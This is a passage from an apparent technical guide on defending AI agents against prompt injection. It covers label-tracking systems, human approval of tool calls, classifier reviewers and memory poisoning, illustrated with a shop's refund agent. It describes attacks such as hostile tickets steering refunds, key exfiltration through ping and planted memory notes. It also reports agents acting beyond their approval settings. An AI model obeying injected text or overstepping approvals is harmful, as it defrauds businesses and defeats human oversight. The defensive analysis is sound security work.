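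For tools that send data out, Microsoft's researchers use a version that requires passing only one of the two tests. If a trusted request leads the agent to send a confidential file, the sender presumably meant it. If the context is untrusted but every recipient may read the data, an attacker can't steal anything. At the shop, this looser rule lets the agent answer customer 88 about her own order. Requiring both tests would forbid that because her ticket is untrusted.

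The $40 refund for the kettle has no such workaround. A payment is a consequential action, so the trust test applies, and the refund fails it because the ticket has made the context untrusted. The label depends on where the text came from, so an honest ticket without the hostile line would block the refund too. An agent with this simple tracking cannot pay customers once it has read their messages.

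### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It answers specific questions written into the plan, and its answers go into variables that the privileged model doesn't read. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

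If an employee asks the agent to refund ticket 311 should the item have arrived broken, the plan might be:

```python
ticket = read_ticket(311)
broken = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Does the customer report a breakage? {ticket}", bool)
order_id = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Which order is this about? {ticket}", int)
if broken:
    order = look_up_order(order_id)
    issue_refund(order_id, order.price_paid)
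```

The ticket's instruction to send an email now has no effect, because the program doesn't contain `send_email` and the ticket can't add it. But the attacker can still influence the values the program uses. For example, a different instruction could cause the quarantined model to identify the ticket as being about order 1077, and the correctly planned refund would then go to the wrong order.

CaMeL therefore also attaches a label, called a capability, to every value. The capability lists the value's sources and permitted readers, and anything computed from the value inherits this information. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, and returns allow or deny. The shop's policy could allow an order number taken from a ticket only if the ticket's sender owns the order. A blanket ban on untrusted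 arguments would be simpler, but it would also block the legitimate refund.

The separation makes the agent less flexible. The privileged model can write branches into the program, but it has to do so before anyone has read the ticket. If customer 88 wants a replacement lid, this program can't provide one. An employee who says only "handle the next ticket" gives the planner almost nothing to plan with. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that deterministic defences such as CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo.

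*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that using Python weakens the guarantees CaMeL can give, because exceptions and values without fixed types make a program's information flows hard to analyse in advance.

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, nevertheless checks many rules about the whole run before the program starts. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every order in which the steps could happen, and a model checker searches that map for violations. One rule forbids `send_money` whenever an untrusted source could have influenced the recipient or the amount. Other rules require something to happen eventually, which a check on individual calls can't express. For example, the shop could require the agent to email the customer after every refund.

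If the checker finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that leads to it, and the planner uses this sequence to repair the plan. No tool has run yet, so there is nothing to undo. The map treats the number of times a loop repeats as unknown, so CaMeLoT will reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who owns the order, still can't be checked until the program runs.

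### FIDES: hiding what the model needn't read

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. It hides only data that would make the context's label more restrictive.

When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the context's. Fields that wouldn't change the context's label go to the model as usual. FIDES stores the others in variables and shows the model only the variables' names. For ticket 311, the model would receive the ticket's number and date, then something like `#read_ticket_0.body` in place of the customer's words. The model can pass that name to a tool, and FIDES substitutes the text and its label when it makes the call. The context remains trusted because the model hasn't read the customer's words.

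The model often needs information about the hidden text. It can query a quarantined model and specify the type of answer, and FIDES stores the answer in another variable. It can also inspect a variable, which adds the contents and their label to the context and so restricts later calls.

Costa and colleagues make the answer's type part of the label. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, while free text can carry instructions. A policy can therefore let the agent act on a yes/no answer from an untrusted ticket but not on a sentence from it. Under this policy, the model could ask whether the customer reports a breakage, inspect the answer and then request the refund. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature in their experiments.

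They tested FIDES on AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, using GPT-4o. With policy checks turned off, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks alone were therefore enough to stop the attacks. The hidden variables mattered for getting work done, as the completion rates without attacks show:

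| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES did worse in travel partly because the policies already let many travel tools run in an untrusted context, so hiding data brought little benefit. GPT-4o also handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were intentional, because those tasks tell the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

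Costa and colleagues reached zero successful attacks only after reclassifying by hand three that AgentDojo's own scoring had counted as successes against FIDES with the checks on. More importantly, they labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive in a field marked trusted. A shop doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face. Its order database looks trustworthy, but the delivery note in each record is text a customer typed at checkout. If the shop labels the whole record trusted, an attacker can put instructions in the delivery note and FIDES will show them to the model.

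Kolluri and colleagues, in a follow-up from the same group, argue that the usual comparison exaggerates the cost of labels. Many real agents ask a person to approve every consequential call, so an ordinary agent's completion rate includes a lot of human work. They counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents using o3-mini finished without needing any approval:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
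|---|---|
| Ordinary, with approval for every consequential call | 24% |
| Ordinary with labels | 36% |
| FIDES | 50% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59% |

PRUDENTIA extends FIDES. It gives the model the labels on its data and the requirements of each tool's policy, so that the model can avoid reading an untrusted field before a payment. Labels can save work if the agent would otherwise have needed approvals. But a company that currently lets its agent act without approvals would complete fewer tasks after introducing labels.

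### FORGE: rules over the history of events

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which records every message, tool call and tool result as a node in a graph, without changing the agent's design. An edge from one event to another means that the earlier event may have influenced the later one. For instance, a model's output depends on every message in its context.

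Before a call runs, FORGE collects everything in the graph that could have led to it and evaluates the company's rules on those events. The rules are in Datalog, a language for database queries in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Slightly adapted, Palumbo and colleagues' rule against data theft reads:

```prolog
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).

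HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so the label spreads through a chain of events of any length. The last rule blocks an outgoing message only if the message depends on both untrusted and sensitive data. After reading a ticket and the fraud guide, the shop's agent couldn't email anyone outside the shop. If it had read no tickets and an employee asked it to send the guide to the shop's lawyer, the rule would allow the email.

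The graph also covers several agents at once. Suppose the support agent reads a hostile ticket and asks a separate payments agent to refund $400. The payments agent has never received the ticket, and the request comes from a fellow agent, so nothing in its context looks suspicious. In FORGE's graph, the payment depends on the request, which depends on the support agent's context, which contains the ticket. A rule that blocks tainted payments therefore still applies.

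Rules can also require an earlier event, such as an approval. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on MALADE, a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. Each agent had to get a supervisor's approval before requesting drug-label data from the US Food and Drug Administration, and an approval from a different session didn't count. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs, with no attacker involved. With FORGE enforcing the rule, they made none. All 15 answers were correct with and without FORGE. The average run time rose from 59 to 67 seconds with FORGE, because blocked agents had to get approval and try again.

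On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, FORGE raised the average completion rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 82.5% to 81.0% on airline tasks. Checking a call took a median of 0.19 milliseconds on the server.

Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE to compare their own provenance policy with FIDES's policy on AgentDojo. FIDES's policy blocks consequential calls from any context containing untrusted text. The provenance policy checks whether the user requested this kind of action and whether the target came from an acceptable source, so it can allow a payment after the agent has read something untrusted. All the runs below used GPT-4o and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence against injection.

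| Additional defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model preselects the tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The provenance policy had nearly twice the task completion rate of FIDES's policy, with similar security. This doesn't show that FORGE beats FIDES as a system, because both policies ran on AgentDojo's built-in agent, which lacks the hidden variables that FIDES relies on to complete tasks. The tool filter completed more tasks than either policy and still stopped most attacks. But it can't stop an attack that uses only tools the task needs. The tested attacks also followed a fixed template, whereas an attacker who knew about the filter could target the tools it leaves available.

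FORGE checks only the channels its developers have connected, so an agent whose code opens a raw network connection bypasses it. Datalog has no built-in support for time, so the shop would have to record and compare timestamps itself to enforce a daily refund budget. A separate counter is probably easier.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Most companies won't rebuild their agents around labels soon. A cruder rule, which needs no tracking, is that no agent should combine all three parts of the "lethal trifecta". Willison introduced the trifecta as a general warning in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), which addresses people who connect tools from different suppliers. A supplier can close a leak in its own product but can't control what customers combine it with. Willison says the only safe course for these users is to avoid combining all three parts.

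A single product can supply all three parts. GitHub's MCP server could read private code, read public issues that anyone can write, and create pull requests that can publish text. Researchers showed that an attacker could use a public issue to make an agent copy private code into a public pull request.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* turned the warning into a design rule, drawing on Willison and on a similarly named rule for Chromium, the open-source browser project. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

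- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. The rule has an exception for agents that need all three properties. According to a summary on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, these agents should work under supervision, such as human approval.

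Meta's rule covers more than data theft because it includes changes of state, but it still allows an agent to both read tickets and pay money, the two capabilities a fraudulent refund requires. The refund limits remain necessary however many of the rule's properties the agent has.

The shop's agent has all three properties, and removing any of them would make it useless for support. The shop can instead reduce the harm by having the agent look up orders with the customer's own credential and email only that customer. A hostile ticket can then make the agent reveal only data that the customer could already read. This is the same condition as the confidentiality test, but the shop enforces it through credentials and a fixed recipient, without tracking labels.

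Counting properties also depends on finding every way the agent can send data out. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but it allowed `ping`, which checks whether a server is reachable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which a hidden instruction made the agent read secret keys and ping a server name that contained them. The routine lookup of that name sent the keys to the attacker. A developer would probably not have listed `ping` as a way to send data out.

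### When labels spread until nothing is allowed

An agent that works all day with one context will eventually read something untrusted and something confidential. From then on, the simple rules block nearly every useful action. Researchers call this label creep, and the ordinary agent's fall from 93% to 20% on Slack tasks shows that it can happen within a single task.

Starting a fresh context for each ticket, labelling individual fields, and using hidden variables all help without requiring anyone to infer which data influenced the model's output. Other proposals try to establish that influence. Costa and colleagues describe one that looks for the messages that mattered, then has the model answer again with only those in its context, so the new answer needs only their labels. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced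 the sensitive arguments of a call, and NeuroTaint, which follows influence through both the model and the surrounding software.

NeuroTaint's developers compared it with FIDES in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026). In 140 harmless scenarios where untrusted data didn't propagate to the action, FIDES wrongly raised an alarm in 94 and NeuroTaint in one. Another 40 scenarios had an implicit flow, where data affects which action the agent takes without appearing in it. For example, if an agent emails the warehouse only when a customer's account is overdrawn, the email reveals the customer's debt, whatever it contains. FIDES missed 23 of the 40 and NeuroTaint missed three. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES guarantees only against explicit flows, so its misses are not surprising.

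These results come from a test by NeuroTaint's own developers. NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 harmless scenarios where several sources overlapped in topic, while FIDES did so in nine. FIDES assumes that everything in the context may have influenced the output, which is often wrong but ensures that an explicit flow never escapes its label. A system that estimates influence, as NeuroTaint does, can remove a label that should have stayed, and an attacker can look for text that makes it do so.

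### Who may lower a label

Useful work often requires an exception to the label rules. Endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted, and declassification lets more people read confidential data. Somebody has to decide whether to allow either one, since the label rules can't determine that.

PRUDENTIA lets the model ask a person to endorse data before the model reads it. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But the person then vouches for the entire email, including any lines they may have skimmed. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because whether someone should receive private information depends heavily on the situation, and they prefer a separate decision for each call.

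The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) handles trusted and untrusted recipients by rule, but uses a model to check the content before sensitive records go to an unknown recipient. The model receives the message and every record that may have contributed to it, so it can detect a paraphrase that a filter on outgoing text would miss. The model can still miss leaks, so the system is only as reliable as the model when the recipient is unknown.

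FIDES's answer types would need no such judgement while the agent works, because a policy can accept every yes/no answer in advance. Each answer gives an attacker only one bit, but that bit can still be valuable. At the shop, the answer to "Does the customer report a breakage?" is worth $40. Several answers together can also reveal more than one bit. Since n yes/no answers can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, 14 are enough to spell out any four-digit order number. A policy that accepts yes/no answers therefore also needs to limit how many the agent may use.

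### False statements in permitted data

Customer 88 may be lying about the kettle. Her ticket contains no hidden instruction, the agent does what the employee asked, and the refund goes to the right person for the right amount. Every label is correct, because labels record where a statement came from and who may read it, not whether it is true.

Hostile text can also do damage without changing any action. If an employee asks for a summary of three emails, an instruction in one of them can make the quarantined model return an empty summary. FIDES will then send the empty summary to the correct person. Costa and colleagues exclude such cases from their count of successful attacks because the agent's sequence of actions hasn't changed. They suggest a stricter policy that requires the arguments to be trusted too, but under that policy the agent could never send a summary of an outsider's email.

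Trusted data can also be wrong, for example when a courier's employee scans the wrong parcel, and a model may misread an accurate order record. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as trusted, so they don't protect the shop from an employee who asks for an improper refund.

The price limit and the refund counter still cap the loss on a false claim. To limit it further, the shop needs evidence from a source the customer doesn't control, such as a warehouse scan of the returned kettle from the shop's own system. A photo of the broken kettle would carry the same untrusted label as the ticket.

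## Human approval of tool calls

The shop's rules can block a $400 refund for a $40 kettle, but they can't verify that the kettle arrived broken. An employee might find out by looking at a photo or calling the customer, so the shop can make the agent wait for an employee's decision before issuing a refund.

Human approval is a person's decision on one specific action before it runs. A rule can send an action for approval, for example through the `escalate` verdict in Microsoft's specification. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies the ways people control agents, and in its scheme only runtime approval pauses the agent until a person decides.

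Consent at setup is broader than approval of a single call. A manager who connects the agent to the payment service and agrees that it may issue refunds is consenting to thousands of refunds that nobody has requested yet. Review afterwards comes too late to prevent anything. An accountant who checks yesterday's refunds may spot a bad one, but the money has gone. An "always allow" button combines approval with consent, because one click approves the current call and creates a standing rule for later ones.

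An agent may act without asking even when its setting says that approval is needed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking, and its request to the tool carried the flag `approvalRequired: false`. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to require an approval prompt.

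### Which calls merit a decision

Approving a call takes an employee's time, so companies should reserve approval for calls that are hard to reverse, expensive, or visible to people outside the company. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) similarly pairs confirmation with commands that delete, overwrite, send or publish.

At the shop, `read_ticket` and `look_up_order` change nothing and can run without approval. `issue_refund` pays out money that the shop may not get back. `send_email` is harder to classify because nobody can recall an email once the customer has read it, but the agent sends one on nearly every ticket, and an employee who had to approve them all would be doing much of the agent's job. The shop could require approval only for emails that promise money or contain account details.

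Approval, like pattern checks, works badly for `run_command` because the text of a command may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an approval prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine whatever code the file contains.

### How an approved $50 becomes $500

Suppose a customer paid $650 for a dishwasher (order 1090) and accepts a $50 refund for a scratched door. The shop's $500 refund cap doesn't apply to refunds that an employee approves. The agent requests `issue_refund` for $50, and an employee approves it. The orchestrator records "refund on ticket 340: approved" and sends the model an instruction to proceed.

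The model has to write the call again. In the meantime, the customer has claimed in a comment on the ticket that support agreed to $500. The model reads the comment and requests $500. The orchestrator finds an approval for a refund on ticket 340 and sends the money. The price limit doesn't block the refund, because $500 is less than the customer paid. The same thing could happen without an attack if the model misplaced a decimal point.

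The shop can prevent this by tying the approval to the exact call. When the model first requests the refund, the orchestrator stores the call and builds the approval prompt from its arguments, adding the price paid and any earlier refunds from the order record. It shouldn't rely on the agent's summary, because the employee might then read $50 and approve a call that contains 500.

The approver also needs the authority to approve that amount. The answer has to reach the orchestrator through a channel that the model can't write to, since "my manager has approved this" in a ticket is only text. Stevens (2026), in *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do*, requires the employee to sign in again shortly before approving, so an unattended screen isn't enough. His design uses a single hash to tie the approval to the employee, task, ticket and exact arguments, and checks it again before anything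 is sent. A version for refunds could look like this:

```python
def fingerprint(call, ticket, employee):
    return sha256_of([call.tool, call.args, ticket, employee])

def release(call, ticket, approval_id, now):
    with db.transaction():
        a = db.get_and_lock(approval_id)
        if a.used or now > a.expires:
            return "deny"
        if a.hash != fingerprint(call, ticket, a.employee):
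            return "deny"
        if call.args["amount"] > refund_limit(a.employee):
            return "deny"
        a.used = True
        db.save(a)
        return "allow"
```

With this check, the $500 call has a different fingerprint from the approved one, so the orchestrator blocks it and shows the employee the larger sum in a new prompt. The approval also works only once and expires, perhaps after ten minutes, because the facts behind it can change. The refund counter still has to run at the moment of payment, in case another refund has gone out since the approval. It would be simpler still to execute the stored call instead of asking the model to write it again.

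A fingerprint covers only what the arguments contain. If the call names a file to attach, someone could change the file after the approval, so the fingerprint should include a hash of the file's contents too.

The employee's refusal needs as much care as her approval. If the agent learns only that she refused a $500 refund, it may try $499. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. The employee could choose between "not this amount" and "no refund on this order".

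### What the approver needs to know

A reviewer can't always recognise a bad call from its exact arguments. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note leads it to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the reviewer would need the file's history to see the problem.

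They had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

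The last prompt said in one sentence that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. After adjustment, it did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but the advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The overall trend is still good reason to write "this would bring refunds on order 1063 to $800, and the customer paid $450" instead of listing past payments.

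Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so they did not experience the fatigue that comes from a day of harmless prompts.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that follows when people answer many prompts, nearly all of them harmless. Most measurements of it come from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

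These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which might mean that they read plans more closely, or only that they have more opinions about plans than about commands.

Users' own reports are more direct evidence. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of those, and uninformative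 prompts in 31.

Anthropic measured attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. It replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six that the reviewer allowed.

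Anthropic ran this study to justify replacing the prompts, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk. Developers would probably be more careful with a live database. But the setting doesn't easily explain the decline within a session, which would be expected from fatigue. Fatigue can't explain the low starting point, though. If fresh reviewers miss five out of six dangerous commands, asking them less often won't be enough to fix the problem.

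Human approval worked better in a study of everyday tasks, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. This group had fewer prompts to answer and blocked 53.9% of the seven.

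A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40%, largely because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. Some joined after random assignment had ended, so this group isn't fully comparable with the others. Some extra actions were welcome. All 31 people in this group who were asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes.

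### Replacing the prompt with a reviewing model

Claude Code's auto mode sends risky actions to a classifier instead of the user. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. For other actions, a quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so persuasive arguments from the agent and hostile instructions in web pages don't reach it directly.

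If the classifier blocks a call, Claude gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. When nobody is there to ask, it stops the process.

Anthropic reports that the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by its own employees. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5%. The slower check removed most of those false blocks, but it also raised the miss rate on 52 real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

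In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had approved. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the shared history. This is the same mistake as treating approval of a $50 refund as approval of any refund on the ticket.

The miss rate depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests with a clear purpose but a deliberately vague scope. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Even among the kinds of action that go to the classifier, it missed 70% of those that exceeded the user's authority.

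| Test of auto mode | Share of bad actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overreach at Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Vague requests, tested by Ji and colleagues | 81% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% |

The classifier seems to do well when the command looks dangerous and badly when the right decision depends on what the user meant. The tests also used different versions of the system, so improvements between versions may explain some of the gap in results.

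Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, but programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK still started with manual approval. OpenAI made a narrower change in Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a separate agent now decides requests to cross the sandbox boundary. The sandbox's limits stay the same, according to the paper, so a mistaken approval has effect only where the main agent asked to go beyond them.

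Anthropic's design would need changes before the shop could use it because, as with Progent, the customer's request arrives in a tool result. A reviewer that never reads tool results can't tell whether the customer asked for a refund, but letting it read them exposes it to prompt injection.

### Whether a person must decide

AWS argues that relying on human approval as the main control sacrifices the agent's autonomy and can cause approval fatigue. It prefers enforced rules, but accepts that people will always have a role in critical operations.

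Others want a person involved in every consequential action. Stevens lets his support agent send a reply that contains no customer data once an employee has approved it, but an employee has to send any reply that contains account data. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% of practitioners said they would never give an agent administrator access to their machine. Despite its test results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

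The best reason to have a person approve tool calls is that the person may know something the system doesn't, such as what the customer said on the phone. A person can also be held responsible for the decision, and the law sometimes requires human oversight. A model reviewing the calls instead may make the same mistake as the agent, especially if both come from the same developer.

The measurements support AWS on the narrower question of whether approval can be the main barrier. They are not a reason to drop approval for a $500 refund, since no study here tested trained staff who review a few large payments a day. But the shop should assume that the employee will sometimes click without reading, and keep the price limit as a rule that her approval can't override.

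How often to ask depends on what each approval saves. Let p be the probability that a call is bad, c the share of bad calls the approver catches, L the loss from a bad call and k the cost of asking. Ignoring good calls that she wrongly refuses, approval is worthwhile if

p × c × L > k.

Suppose one in 50 large refunds is fraudulent, each fraud costs $400, and asking an employee for approval costs $1. An employee who catches half the frauds saves $4 per request. If she catches only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, she saves $1.09, which barely covers the cost of asking. If the refunds are $40 and one in 1,000 is fraudulent, even a perfect reviewer saves only four cents per request. Adding those refunds to her queue would waste her time and probably make her less attentive to the large ones.

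### Ways to ask less often

With a spending cap, the shop could let refunds of up to $50 run without approval and send larger ones to an employee. The $50 limit has to apply to the order's total refunds, including earlier ones, and the daily budget should apply to the refunds that nobody approves.

An agent can draft an email and leave an employee to send it. She can correct a sentence instead of rejecting the whole draft, and if she forgets about it, the email isn't sent. She still has to read each draft carefully to catch mistakes, and a long queue of well-written drafts encourages skimming, as a long queue of approval prompts does.

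Delays suit payments. The shop could hold each refund for an hour before releasing it, but this helps only if a person or program checks the refunds during that hour. For example, code could look for several refunds to the same card and hold those for an employee to review.

An agent can act without prior approval if its actions can be undone. Claude Code edits project files without review partly because developers can inspect the changes in version control. Similarly, a database can mark records as deleted and erase them weeks later. This works only if the agent can't also erase the saved copies, as it could at PocketOS, and if the recovery period is longer than the shop takes to notice a mistake. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone, so that people can focus on the ones that can't.

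A recovery period doesn't help once an email has given a neighbour's address to a stranger, so the shop has to restrict who can receive the email or check the message before it goes out.

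## Memory: what an agent may store and what a memory may authorise

An employee's approval of a refund works once and then expires. But suppose the agent saves the note "Customer 88 is pre-approved for refunds" while closing the ticket. When the customer writes again a month later, the orchestrator adds the note to the context. The model may then request a second refund, which the employee never approved, without asking what is broken.

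The same note could also have come from a sentence in the customer's ticket. Memory poisoning means planting content in an agent's memory to misdirect later sessions. To prevent it, the shop has to limit what the agent may store and decide which stored information may authorise a call.

### What "memory" covers

Developers use the word for several kinds of information, which differ mainly in who can write them:

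| Kind | Who writes it | How long it lasts | Its role in a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of one session | The orchestrator, from instructions, messages and tool results | Until the session ends | The model uses it to propose the call |
| Long-term memory | The agent | Across sessions, until someone deletes it | It can suggest what to look up |
| Retrieved documents | Staff, suppliers or anyone else who can add a file | Until someone replaces them | They can explain the shop's policy |
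| The orchestrator's records, such as approvals and refunds so far | Ordinary code, when the event happens | As long as the shop keeps them | Rules treat them as fact |

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into facts, experiences and procedures. The shop's agent might store the fact that a customer prefers French, the experience of a courier accepting a claim after receiving a photo, or the procedure for handling a broken kettle. A false procedure can do the most damage, because the agent follows it whenever a similar task comes up.

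Long-term memories and documents usually reach the model the same way. Software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a ticket arrives, the orchestrator finds the few entries whose embeddings are closest to the ticket's and copies those entries into the context. Closeness only measures whether an entry is on the topic, so a false entry about refunds can rank as high as a true one.

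The orchestrator's records deserve more trust because no model output can create them. An approval record exists because an employee signed in and approved a call, and the refund total changed because the payment code updated it. Whether data counts as agent memory doesn't depend on where it is stored. If the shop gave its agent a tool for setting a `pre_approved` field on a customer's account, that field would be agent memory too, even in the same database as the order prices.

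### The pre-approved customer

The note about customer 88 could have several origins, and the stored sentence is identical in each case. The agent may have generalised from one refund that an employee approved. The customer may have claimed to be pre-approved. The agent may also have noticed that her last three refunds went through and drawn its own conclusion.

The code that authorises refunds should therefore ignore the note. It looks for an unused, unexpired approval of this exact call, finds none and asks an employee. If the shop pre-approves some customers, such as a hotel that buys fifty kettles a year, a manager can list them, each with a limit and an end date, in a table that the agent can read but not change. The note can still prompt the model to check that table.

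The note can still cause harm even if the authorising code ignores it. If refunds of up to $50 run without approval, the model decides whether a $40 refund is due, and the note may lead it to skip the usual request for a photo. The price limit and the refund counter cap the loss at $40 but don't prevent it. For such calls, the shop has to keep the note out of the context or require evidence that the model can't supply itself.

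Memories can also supply a call's arguments. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) uses rules for which kinds of source may authorise each argument. In its example, the recipient of a bank transfer may come from a trusted bill or from the user's current request. An item on an outside to-do list may appear in the context, but it can't authorise the recipient. Under similar rules at the shop, the recipient of an email could come only from the customer's record, and no memory could authorise any argument of `issue_refund`.

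If the model proposes a recipient from a forbidden source and a trusted bill names a different one, MemLineage can substitute the recipient from the bill and retry the call. This saves work when only the recipient was wrong. But if hostile text also prompted the payment, the corrected call would pay a genuine supplier money that nobody had asked the agent to send. For payments, asking the user would be safer.

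### From a ticket to a changed call

A poisoned memory causes harm in four steps. The false statement about pre-approval enters through a tool result, when `read_ticket` returns the customer's message. The agent stores it, perhaps in a summary of the ticket. Weeks later, the customer opens a new ticket about a refund, and the orchestrator retrieves the summary because it's on the same subject. The model then requests a refund that it would otherwise have questioned.

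The storage step doesn't require a command to remember anything. Dash and colleagues describe four ways in which content gets stored:

- The text tells the agent to save something, and it does.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save useful information, and the model judges the text to be useful.
- The context becomes too long or the session ends, and the model condenses the conversation into a summary that it keeps.
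- The agent finishes a task and turns the steps it took into a reusable procedure.

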